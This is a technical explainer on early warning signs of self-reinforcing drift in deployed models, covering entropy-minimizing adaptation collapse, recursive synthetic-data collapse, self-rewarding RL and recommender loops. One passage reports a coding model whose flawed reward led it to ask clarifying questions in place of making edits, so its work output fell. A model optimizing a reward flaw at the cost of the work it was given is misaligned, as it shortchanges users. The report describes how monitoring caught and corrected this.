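# Early warning signs of self-reinforcing drift in deployed learning systems

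## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own errors

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs match the answers supplied with a set of examples. In the simplest case, training ends there and the operator deploys a fixed model. Many deployed systems keep learning, because a fixed model becomes less accurate as prices, slang, cameras and customers change. Some operators retrain the model on fresh data every few hours or every few months. Others let the model adjust itself to each batch of inputs as it arrives.

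The new data that a deployed model learns from often depend on its earlier outputs. A photo tagger may learn from tags it supplied, and a video site may learn from the viewing habits of people for whom it picked videos. Self-reinforcing drift occurs when learning from such data changes the model so that an error makes more of the same error likely.

A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the word "fox" that a biologist writes under a photograph of a fox. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. If a tagging model labels the same photograph "dog", for example, the next training run uses "dog" as the correct answer.

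*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the general loop using a hypothetical image tagger trained on photographs from the internet. Some users tag their new pictures by hand, and others accept the tagger's suggestions. In each round, the training pool grows by *m* human-tagged pictures and *k* model-tagged pictures, and the developer retrains on the whole pool.

Their example of how this goes wrong is a set of photographs of women in health care, in which nothing visible separates doctors from nurses and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most likely label will label every picture "nurse". If the pool starts with 300 pictures, 200 of them labeled "nurse", and each round adds 100 human-labeled and 100 model-labeled pictures, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67 to 73 percent after one round and approaches 83 percent over later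 rounds. Without new human labels, it would approach 100 percent.

A tagger that labeled a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" would leave the share of "nurse" tags unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto use this idea to derive a bound. If training never makes the outputs more skewed than the training data by more than δ, the expected skew stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m* after any number of rounds, where *m* and *k* are the numbers of human and model tags. The bound is 2δ when those numbers are equal and 10δ when there are nine model tags for every human one. The result assumes that the tagger does not influence which pictures people take, and the equivalent assumption fails for recommenders.

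### Four loops

**A classifier that adapts on its own predictions.** Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabeled inputs it receives, usually by making its predictions more confident. Suppose a wildlife camera that sorts animals by species was trained only on pictures from clear days, and then fog sets in. For each foggy picture, the model gives a probability distribution over species. If the picture shows a fox, the model might give 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for fox. Prediction entropy, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how uncertain that distribution is, in nats. It is 0.69 for an even split between two animals, 0.67 for the 0.6/0.4 split, 0.06 for a 0.99/0.01 split, and zero for complete confidence.

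The update changes the parameters to lower the entropy. With two classes, let *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) be the model's lean toward "dog", where *p* is the probability it assigns to "dog". A small step that lowers entropy by adjusting *z* directly adds an amount proportional to *z p*(1 − *p*), which has the same sign as *z*. The step therefore strengthens the model's existing lean, whatever the true animal is. This helps when most leans are right. Here, the model becomes more confident that the fox is a dog, and because all pictures share the same parameters, it may also start out closer to "dog" on the next foggy picture of a fox.

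*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how such errors accumulate over a long run until the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs. In this end state, called collapse, outputs concentrate on a few classes, answers or modes regardless of the input. The wildlife camera has collapsed when it labels 97 out of 100 pictures "dog", whether they show foxes, deer or wet grass. Low entropy alone does not prove collapse, because a good classifier on a clear day also assigns high confidence to nearly every picture, but its output distribution (the shares of the different answers over a period) still covers all the species that walk past.

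Developers train a new generative model on a collection of text or images, some of it machine-made. People publish that model's outputs, which then become part of the next collection. Each such round is called a generation. An error returns as ordinary training data, usually with nothing to show where it came from. A rare expression that happens to be missing from the collection may vanish from the next model.

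The web contains plenty of AI-generated text that could feed this loop. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. On the most central sites of the web, the share was under 12 percent. These are shares of pages, and the share of any model's training text may differ.

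The severity of the feedback loop depends a good deal on how much earlier data developers discard. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, distinguish replacement, where each generation learns only from the latest batch, from accumulation, where earlier data stay in the pool and can stabilize the process. Many of the most pessimistic predictions assume full replacement, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider unrealistic. They also counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research literature, ranging from loss of variety to any increase in error on real data, so two papers that report collapse may be describing different things.

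*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on questions without an answer key by rewarding it for matching its own most common answer. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a majority vote selects one as the pseudo-label. Answers that match the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. A reinforcement-learning step then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely.

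Suppose the right answer is 15, but of the 64 answers, 30 are "12", 20 are "15" and the rest are scattered. Only the "12" answers are rewarded, so their share of the vote tends to rise in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this failure. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless reported large gains on mathematics problems, and the reason is the same as with the wildlife camera. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or consensus sharpen the preferences it started with. This works when confidence goes together with correctness and fails badly otherwise.

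The operator of a recommender system retrains its model on a log of what people clicked, bought or watched, so that it can predict what they will want next. These predictions determine what people see, which in turn determines much of the next log. If the model overrates a video, the system displays it prominently, more people watch it, and the log then supports the rating. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how popular items become more dominant as a result, while others stay obscure.

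Whether such an error grows or dies out depends on how strongly predictions influence behavior. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) models average watch time as *s* + β*f*, where *s* is the watch time due to the video's quality, *f* is the predicted watch time, and β is the strength of the prediction's influence. Retraining replaces *f* with *s* + β*f*. If the model overrates one of two equally good videos, the gap between their predictions halves at each retraining when β is 0.5 and grows by 10% when β is 1.1. Hardt also proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions makes the process settle even when β is large.

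Such loops can be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work and ships a new version as often as every five hours. At one point, the reward could not penalize Composer for code it didn't write, so training pushed the model to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of edits fell. The developers noticed this shift in the output distribution through monitoring and changed the reward.

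### Why the operator cannot simply watch accuracy

The obvious safeguard is to compare outputs with the truth and stop when accuracy drops, but this requires true labels, which tend to come late or not at all. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Somebody has to pay a biologist to label the wildlife camera's images. For language models, He and colleagues point out that reliable answers become harder to obtain once a model matches the experts in a specialized field.

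A less obvious problem is that the labels may themselves be products of the loop. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) finds this pattern in recommenders, generated data and clinical systems, where the data record events that a model has already helped shape. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct. Hardt's watch-time model shows a milder version. With *s* at 2 minutes and β at 0.5, the predictions settle at 4 minutes, and people do watch for 4 minutes on average. The forecast matches the log perfectly, even though the recommender causes half of the viewing.

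Ordinary software monitoring doesn't reveal a model's prediction errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system can stay online and return valid responses while its predictions get worse. Operators therefore rely on labeled audits and proxies. A labeled audit checks a sample of recent cases against trustworthy labels from outside the loop. Audits are sound but cost money, so they tend to be small or infrequent. A proxy is a quantity computed without labels that stands in for the unknown error, such as average prediction entropy or the share of the most common answer. Proxies take little enough computation to run on every batch.

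### A failing model or a changed world

A proxy can change even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose the share of "deer" among the camera's predictions rises from 10 to 60 percent within a week. Adaptation may have gone wrong, with the model increasingly predicting "deer" whatever the animal, or a herd may have moved into the valley. Nobody can tell which from the shares alone.

If the herd has changed and the camera still recognizes the animals, the change is a benign shift, meaning a change in the incoming data that does not push the model's error above the tolerated level. If the tolerated error is 10 percent and the error rises from 6 to 7 percent, the shift is benign however far the shares have moved. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, lists four datasets, including ones on hospital readmissions and credit defaults, where standard shift detectors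 fire clearly although the loss of accuracy stays below the paper's threshold for harm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that an operator cannot tell from detecting a shift how it affects the model.

The cause of a shift also doesn't determine whether it does harm. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish external shifts, such as an aging population, from shifts caused by the model's deployment, as when a triage system alters which patients arrive. The fog was external and did harm, while a recommender can change what people watch without its error rising at all. The two kinds of shift can also combine. After the herd moves in, the camera adapts for a week on little but deer, then starts to label foxes as deer. An operator who correctly attributed the first jump to the herd could easily accept the second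 without checking it.

### Three numbers for judging a warning sign

A warning sign becomes an alarm when someone attaches a rule to it, such as "alert when one answer exceeds 20 percent of outputs". Three numbers measure how well the alarm works. The share of collapses caught is the fraction of collapsing systems in which the alarm fires before visible failure. Visible failure is the point at which a standard measure, such as accuracy, crosses a stated limit. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy systems or periods in which the alarm fires. Lead time is the time from the alarm to visible failure, in steps, generations or days.

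An invented example shows the trade-off between them. Some cameras normally record ten species in equal numbers, so the most common answer makes up about 10 percent of the total. Ten of the cameras collapse. In eight of these, one answer takes over, its share doubling every week from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 percent, and accuracy crosses the limit on day 21. The other two collapse onto three answers at once, none of which gets much above a third. Another hundred cameras stay healthy, but over the month a migration or mating season raises the top share above 20 percent in 15 of them, and above 40 percent in two.

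With the threshold at 20 percent, the alarm detects all ten collapses and gives two weeks' notice of the eight simple ones, but it also goes off for 15 of the 100 healthy cameras. At 40 percent, it goes off for only two healthy cameras, but it gives only one week's notice and misses the two collapses that spread over three answers. No single threshold is best for detection, notice and false alarms, though a better sign or a rule that combines signs might be.

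A false-alarm rate means little without its unit and time span. A check with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day has about a 26 percent chance of at least one in a month, if the days are independent. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare collapse is. At the lower threshold, 10 of the 25 alarms were real, but if only one camera had collapsed, 15 of 16 would have been false. Lead time depends on where the operator sets the limit for failure, since a laxer limit makes the same alarm look earlier. Some research measures the delay after harm begins rather than the notice given before it becomes visible. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for instance, limits the probability of a false alarm and then tries to shorten the time needed to detect a harmful shift.

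Nobody seems to have published numbers of this kind for most monitors in use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

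## Falling prediction entropy

For a classifier that adapts on its own predictions, the most readily available proxy is the average prediction entropy over a batch, because the update already computes it. The entropy of one prediction over *C* classes, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* ln *p*, ranges from zero to ln *C*, its value when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose the wildlife camera distinguishes only foxes, dogs and deer, so entropy cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The table shows the probabilities it assigns to each animal for a batch of three foggy pictures, followed by two possible outcomes of adaptation.

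| Animal in the picture | Before adapting | After adapting well | After collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| Deer | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |

At first the three entropies are 0.90, 0.39 and 1.03, with an average of 0.77. After either outcome the average is 0.11, because entropy doesn't depend on which class holds the 0.98. Only the share of answers going to each class distinguishes the two outcomes. Lim and colleagues observe that objectives that greatly sharpen confidence also strongly affect class concentration, the crowding of predictions into a few classes.

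### A goal and a symptom

*Tent* (2020) made entropy the training objective for adaptation. Its method, TENT, lowers the mean entropy of each test batch and needs no labels, since entropy depends only on predictions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), TENT adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers. *Tent* acknowledged that too much progress on a substitute task can hurt performance on the real one, and that other methods therefore had to limit their updates, but said an entropy objective needed no such limits.

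Later experiments contradict this. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran TENT on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs from 1,000 categories with 15 types of artificial corruption, feeding in the images class by class. With one vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, TENT raised accuracy from 29.1 to 54.4 percent on defocused images but lowered it from 6.7 to 1.4 percent on images with shot noise. TENT's objective in both runs was to minimize prediction entropy, so a fall in entropy under TENT mainly shows that the optimizer works.

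### SAR's floor

In the same paper, Niu and colleagues proposed SAR, a method that treats extremely low entropy as the sign of collapse. They had seen TENT cause a ResNet-50, another standard classifier, to give every severely noisy image the same label. As the model collapsed, its gradients, which determine how far each update moves the parameters, grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero. Entropy has a known range, which makes it easier to use as a warning sign than gradient size, whose scale differs between models and corruptions.

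SAR skips any image whose prediction entropy exceeds 0.4 ln 1000, or 2.76 nats, as too uncertain to learn from. It updates the model on the rest, using a variant of entropy minimization that favors parameter settings at which entropy changes little under small perturbations. After each update, it updates a moving average of entropy, *e*, to 0.9*e* + 0.1*E*, where *E* is the entropy just measured. When *e* drops below 0.2, SAR restores the original values of the parameters it has been adapting.

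If the average stands at 1.0 and every new measurement is 0.05, the rule fires after 18 updates. A single prediction's entropy falls to the floor at about 95 percent confidence if one other class has all the remaining probability, or at about 98 percent if the remainder is spread over 999 classes. The floor does not scale with the number of classes, so it is 3 percent of the maximum entropy for a 1,000-class model and 29 percent for a two-class model. A healthy two-class model that is usually 97 percent confident has an entropy of 0.13, which would trigger resets repeatedly.

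In SAR's original tests, the floor rescued some runs but not others. With the vision transformer and class-ordered images, adding it to SAR's other safeguards raised accuracy from 19.7 to 49.1 percent on snow and from 22.1 to 48.3 percent on frost, and changed nothing on the other 13 corruptions. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy stayed at 37.0 percent, and accuracy on elastically distorted images was 9.2 percent with or without the floor, about half the 18.7 percent the model achieved without adaptation. When the floor was added to EATA, another method that minimizes entropy, the vision transformer still scored 21.7 percent on low-contrast images, against 43.9 percent without adaptation. Resetting the models would have helped in these last two cases, but the rule did not reset them.

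SAR performs much worse than its successors in newer tests. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of SAR's developers, reports 21.9% higher accuracy for their new version, SAR², when a ResNet-50 adapted continuously to a stream with a shifting mix of classes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAR on a vision transformer that received one image at a time, with 5,000 images for each corruption. SAR's mean error was 46.1%, compared with 55.8% for the unadapted model, but in fog its error was 82.0%, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted model. Since a reset restores the unadapted model, SAR must have spent much of the fog in a worse state than a reset would have produced.

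In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave a ResNet-50 one image at a time, in random order. SAR's accuracy averaged 35.9 percent and was only 13.0 percent on elastically distorted images. Their own method averaged 49.6 percent.

SAR's moving average is also more likely to fall below the 0.2 floor by chance when the model updates on single images. The last 20 updates carry 88 percent of the weight in the average. They cover 1,280 images with batches of 64 but only 20 with single images, so a short run of clear pictures can push the average below the floor.

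### How accuracy can rise first and then collapse

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the decline in an example with only two inputs, where two classes form clouds of points in a plane. The model multiplies each coordinate by an adjustable scale and then applies logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary and assigns higher confidence to points farther from it. The model is trained on clean data and then adapted to a corrupted version in which the clouds are rotated slightly and spread out, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Adaptation changes only the two scales, to lower average entropy over 300,000 points.

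With moderate noise, the model reaches a setting with high accuracy and stays there. With stronger noise, it passes through a similar setting and reaches one where both entropy and accuracy are low. Strong noise scatters many points far along a direction that is almost unrelated to their class. When the model gives weight to that direction, most points move away from its decision boundary and its predictions become confident, but the side each point falls on is largely random. Entropy minimization lowers entropy throughout, so the entropy curve need not change direction when accuracy starts to fall.

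In the same example, the adapted weights should keep growing. Suppose a point has a score of 1 under logistic regression, which gives a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. Multiplying both scales by ten raises the score to 10 and lowers the entropy to about 0.0005. No point crosses the decision boundary, so accuracy stays the same, but the larger weights still do better on the objective.

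To test whether growing weights could serve as an alarm in a real network, Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 without resets on CCC, their benchmark of 7.5-million-image streams in which one corruption gradually changes into another. The weights grew in every layer, but the growth became obvious only well after accuracy had collapsed. In that experiment, a limit on weight size would have detected the failure only after it happened.

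Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model, whether or not its outputs concentrate on a few classes. TENT collapsed by this definition at all three difficulty levels of CCC. At the middle level, its accuracy averaged 1.4 percent, against 17.3 percent for the unadapted model. Their remedy, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps and reached 38.9 percent. It works because adaptation is quick. In a separate test, a filtered version of entropy minimization reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Any entropy alarm that triggers resets should have to outperform this fixed schedule, which needs no monitoring.

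Entropy minimization can also run for a long time without harm. On CIFAR10-C, a benchmark with small images and ten classes, TENT had not collapsed after 100 million images.

### Erasing parts of the image

Doloriel and colleagues' method, SEGA, measures how sharply a model's prediction entropy changes when part of an image is erased. The model sees each image in full, then with about 10 percent of its area erased, then with about 20 percent erased. The sensitivity score is the average absolute change in entropy between consecutive versions. If one model's entropies are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, the changes are 0.05 and 0.15, and the score is 0.10. If a second model's entropies are 0.05, 0.65 and 1.55, its score is 0.75. The second model looks slightly more confident on the full image, but its confidence depends on details that a small patch can remove.

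Doloriel and colleagues expect scores to rise as a model drifts toward collapse, because its overconfident predictions should be brittle. They call this an empirically supported heuristic and claim no formal causal link. SEGA keeps a moving average of the score and records that average's lowest value. After at least 50 steps, it restores the original weights whenever the average exceeds seven times that value. It also skips updates on roughly the least sensitive fifth of images, on which the model is already stable.

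In the one-image-at-a-time test on ImageNet-C, SEGA had a mean error of 37.1 percent, compared with 40.8 for RDumb and 46.1 for SAR. With the corruptions mixed image by image, the errors were 39.7, 41.5 and 43.9 percent, respectively. Most of SEGA's benefit came from the reset rule. With neither resets nor skipping, the error on ImageNet-C was 62.2 percent, worse than with no adaptation. Resets alone reduced it to 37.7 percent, and skipping alone reduced it to 49.0. On CIFAR10-C, the error was 11.1 percent with resets alone, close to the full method's 10.8, and 67.0 with skipping alone.

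This is good evidence that resetting on the sensitivity signal keeps adaptation stable, but weaker evidence that the signal gives early warning. The main ablation switches the resets on and off but does not compare them with equally frequent resets on a timer, and RDumb differs from SEGA in its training objective as well as its reset rule. The accuracy figures also don't show how many resets were unnecessary. A false alarm makes SEGA lose some useful adaptation, whereas a human operator might spend an afternoon dealing with one.

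The signal also depends on the kind of damage. Erasing blocks of the image gave the 37.1 percent error, while rotating it gave 63.8 percent and shifting it gave 71.3 percent. Doloriel and colleagues tuned the settings on ImageNet-C and reused them on the other datasets, all of which had artificial corruptions. The reset rule also has a weakness in principle, because its lowest value can only go down. One stretch of very easy images therefore permanently lowers the threshold, and ordinary images may cross it later.

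### When the inputs change

On live traffic, prediction entropy depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose a camera's healthy model averages 0.2 nats on clear pictures and 1.0 on foggy ones. If 60 percent of the pictures are foggy, the overall average is 0.68. When the fog lifts, the average drops to 0.2, and an alarm set to go off below 0.25 is triggered even though the model has not changed.

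Harder inputs can hide a real decline in the same way. Suppose 20 percent of the camera's pictures are foggy at first, and its average entropy is 0.36. The camera then drifts toward overconfidence, and its entropy falls to 0.1 on clear pictures and 0.6 on foggy ones, while the share of foggy pictures rises to 60 percent. The average rises slightly to 0.40, even though entropy has fallen by at least 40 percent on each kind of picture.

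A drifting model may also produce high entropy for part of a run, and an entropy floor cannot detect trouble there. Doloriel and colleagues plotted entropy along the stream and found that SAR and RDumb were often above 2.76 nats, SAR's cutoff for predictions too uncertain to learn from. SAR exceeded this level on 19.7 percent of images, compared with 10.4 percent for SEGA.

One response is to reset the model when entropy departs from its recent level in either direction. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when entropy is more than 2.5 running standard deviations from its running mean. On the middle level of CCC, this gave 44.2 percent accuracy, compared with 41.6 percent for RDumb's fixed timer. The study is small, with one author and nine streams. According to the paper, entropy jumps when the image corruption changes, for instance from fog to snow, so the rule partly detects those changes.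 A reset at that moment may help because the old adaptation no longer suits the new images, whether or not the model had begun to reinforce its own errors.

### Entropy on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of inputs that the operator puts to the model again and again. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the results must come from the model. Write *h*(*M*, *D*) for the average entropy of model *M* on data *D*. Between two dates, the change on live traffic splits into two parts:

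*h*(*M*₁, *D*₁) − *h*(*M*₀, *D*₀) = [*h*(*M*₁, *D*₁) − *h*(*M*₀, *D*₁)] + [*h*(*M*₀, *D*₁) − *h*(*M*₀, *D*₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of learning, and the second is the effect of new inputs. In the example with increasing fog, learning contributed −0.28 and the fog +0.32, so average entropy on live traffic rose by only 0.04. It would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.35 on an anchor set with equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures. The operator could instead run a frozen copy of the original model on the live pictures and compare its average entropy with the current model's. This measures the first bracket directly but requires a second prediction for every picture.

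The anchors must stay out of the training stream, or the model will learn to be confident about them in particular. If the network uses batch normalization, the anchors should also always run as the same batch, because the network computes some of its internal statistics from the images it processes together. Otherwise, a change in the other images in the batch could change the anchors' entropy.

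Successful adaptation also makes a model more confident, so even with these precautions, a fall in anchor entropy does not show that the model has got worse. Anchors that should leave a good model unsure, such as an empty frame or an animal almost entirely hidden by grass, provide better evidence. If the camera starts assigning a 98 percent probability to a dog being in an empty frame, something has gone wrong, and a change in the weather cannot explain it.

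SAR² uses a similar measurement. It averages the model's internal representations of the different classes and computes the entropy of the prediction at that central point, where the model should favor no class. Under severe corruption, this measure of bias grew at an accelerating rate early in adaptation, which its developers interpret as a sign of approaching collapse. However, the central point is computed partly from the incoming stream, so it is not a fixed reference point.

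OriTTA, a method from Hwang and colleagues, stores one image per predicted class, starting with synthetic ones, and periodically reclassifies them all. If too many receive the same label, it resets the model. This trigger measures class concentration rather than entropy. New images gradually replace the old ones, but a run of deer images cannot fill the memory with deer unless the model assigns them to other classes. In 100 runs on foggy images, OriTTA never collapsed, while some recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of runs. OriTTA also changes the training objective, so the trigger alone does not account for this result.

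Entropy on a suitable anchor set is easier to interpret than entropy on live traffic, and betting-based tests of the hypothesis of no change can turn it into an alarm with a known error rate. How much warning it gives has to be measured, and it can miss drift on kinds of input that the anchor set leaves out. If all the anchor images come from clear days, for example, the camera can keep classifying them correctly and with steady confidence while it learns to label every fox in fog as a dog.

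## Loss of diversity and rare cases under retraining on generated data

When each version of a generative model learns from the previous version's outputs, rare cases tend to disappear long before the outputs as a whole become noticeably less varied. Chance alone produces this pattern, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly.

### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a model writes wildlife reports, each about a single animal, and one report in 1,000 is about a lynx. The next model learns only from a sample of 1,000 of these reports and reproduces each animal's share of the sample exactly. The probability that the sample contains no lynx is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If that happens, the new model never writes about lynxes, and neither do its successors, because each learns only from its predecessor's reports. The chance of dropping out this way is 0.004 percent for an animal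 that appears in one report in 100 and 90 percent for one that appears in one report in 10,000.

Overall diversity barely changes. One measure of it is the probability that two randomly chosen reports describe different animals, D = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of animal *i*. Each report by the new model in effect repeats one of its 1,000 training reports. Two new reports repeat the same one with probability 1/1,000, in which case they describe the same animal. Otherwise they repeat two independent reports by the old model, which differ with probability D. The new model's expected diversity is therefore D(1 − 1/1,000), which is 0.1 percent lower than the old model's.

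Over ten generations, the probability that the lynx has disappeared rises to about 84 percent, while expected diversity falls by only 1 percent. If the original reports include 100 animals as rare as the lynx, about 37 of them vanish in the first generation. Their combined share stays at 10 percent on average because the survivors become more common, so an operator who tracked "rare animals" as a single category would miss the loss. Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Suresh and colleagues in which the time a model took to forget a word grew linearly with the word's frequency in the original text.

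A normal distribution repeatedly refitted to its own samples narrows in much the same way. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, study the case where the mean is known. They draw *n* values, estimate the variance from them, draw *n* new values using that estimate, and repeat. Each estimate is right on average, but the errors multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original. The logarithm of the variance therefore drifts down by about 1/*n* per generation, and after *T* generations a typical run has about e^(−*T*/*n*) of its original variance. With *n* = 100, that is 37 percent after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. In 10,000 simulated runs, the share with 5 percent or less of the original variance rose from about 10 percent after 100 generations to over 70 percent after 500.

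In a few runs, the variance instead grew enormously, so the average squared error increases without limit even though nearly every run narrows. Xu and colleagues argue that averages over many runs are a poor guide to what happens to a real model, which goes through the process only once.

Extreme values become rarer faster than the variance shrinks. With 100 draws per generation, a typical run loses 10 percent of its variance in about ten generations. By then, the share of draws more than three original standard deviations from the mean has fallen by 42 percent.

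Real generators also systematically overproduce common outputs. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that the usual ways of choosing a language model's next word favor likely sequences, so even a perfect model would produce too many of them. If this bias removes 10 percent of the remaining variance in each generation, about 35 percent is left after ten generations, regardless of sample size. With 10,000 draws per generation, chance alone would take about 1,000 generations to remove 10 percent.

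### Early collapse, late collapse and other definitions

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) introduced the terms early and late model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the data, where the rare cases are. It might stop writing about lynxes, for example. In late collapse, the model mixes up separate modes, or clusters of similar cases, and its output bears little resemblance to the original data. It might then describe every animal as a blend of fox and dog.

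Schaeffer and colleagues found the eight definitions of model collapse mentioned earlier by annotating 28 papers by hand. Which warning sign to use depends on which definition the operator has in mind. The table merges the three definitions that concern error on real data and pairs each row with a suitable sign.

| What counts as collapse | Suitable sign |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit | Error on held-out real data |
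| Variance shrinks toward zero | Spread of the outputs |
| Modes disappear or merge | Share of outputs in each mode |
| The tail disappears | Coverage of known rare cases |
| Outputs appear that the real data do not support | Share of outputs close to real examples |
| Extra training data help less than before | Error at several training-set sizes |

One experiment in the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper shows that these signs do not always appear together. They repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on its own output and measured its perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per word, so a higher value means worse prediction. Perplexity rose, fell somewhat, and then leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's value. An alarm triggered only by continually rising error would not have gone off. But the later models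 began to write text that the original model would never have produced, which counts as collapse under the definition based on unsupported outputs.

When each generation of the refitted bell curve also re-estimates the mean, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth to the mean drifting away from its true value rather than to the vanishing tails. A measure of spread cannot detect this drift, because moving every output by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

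### Measures and their blind spots

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-*n* is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. For *n* = 1, this is the type-token ratio. The text "a fox ran a fox hid a fox slept" has nine words, five of them different, and eight pairs of consecutive words, six of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.56 and its distinct-2 is 0.75.

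Both ratios fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so an operator has to compare samples of equal length. Losing rare words also changes the ratios very little. If a sample of 100,000 words contains 10,000 different ones, losing 50 rare words lowers the type-token ratio from 0.1000 to 0.0995. Nonsense words raise the ratio, and a model that repeatedly describes the same scene in different words keeps a high ratio.

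Embedding diversity can detect that last problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text or image, so similar items have similar lists. Embedding diversity is the average distance over all pairs of *N* outputs, 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)) Σ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), where *d* is often one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Common outputs dominate this average. Suppose ordinary wildlife reports are on average 0.3 apart and 0.9 from the lynx reports, which make up 0.1 percent of the total. Losing every lynx report lowers the average distance only from 0.3012 to 0.3000.

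Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately, while a single diversity score mixes them. Precision is the share of generated items that lie close to at least one real item, and recall is the share of real items that lie close to at least one generated item. In a common version, item A counts as close to item B if A is no farther from B than B's *k*-th nearest neighbor of the same kind (real or generated) as B. Recall gives every real item equal weight, so losing the lynxes lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points. A stray generated image can hide even that drop, because it is far from other generated images, so the area that counts as close to it is large and may include rare real images that the model can no longer produce.

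Coverage of a reference list measures the tail directly. The operator lists *R* rare cases, searches a sample of outputs for them, and divides the number found by *R*. The sample must be large because small samples often miss rare cases, which is also how retraining loses them. A model that still produces each of 100 rare cases once in 1,000 outputs will show, on average, only about 63 of them in a sample of 1,000 and about 95 in a sample of 3,000. Coverage also doesn't measure the loss of cases missing from the list.

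If a model assigns probabilities, the operator can avoid this sampling noise by measuring the model's loss on the listed cases. Loss is the penalty for giving a real example a low probability. Schaeffer and colleagues call the average loss on improbable real data the tail risk. If rare cases make up 1 percent of the data and their loss doubles from 5 to 10 while the loss on everything else stays at 2, the overall average rises only from 2.03 to 2.08. The operator can also use the list as an anchor set for tracking entropy across generations. Most of these measures also apply to the items a recommender displays.

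### Ten rounds of retraining in a language model

Gambetta and colleagues tested several measures on Llama2-7B, an older open-weight language model with seven billion parameters. In each of ten steps, the model extended the same 1,000 human-written prompts from 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to at most 128, and the researchers then trained it further on the resulting documents. The prompts came from Wikipedia articles, BBC news and abstracts of computational linguistics papers. The researchers trained a control model only on human-written documents.

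The sampling settings cut off much of the tail of unlikely words at every step. Suppose two words fit a gap at odds of 10 to 1. The temperature of 0.6 raises these odds to the power 1/0.6, which gives about 46 to 1. The model then samples only from the most likely words that together reach 90 percent probability. The common word exceeds 90 percent by itself, so the rarer word is never sampled.

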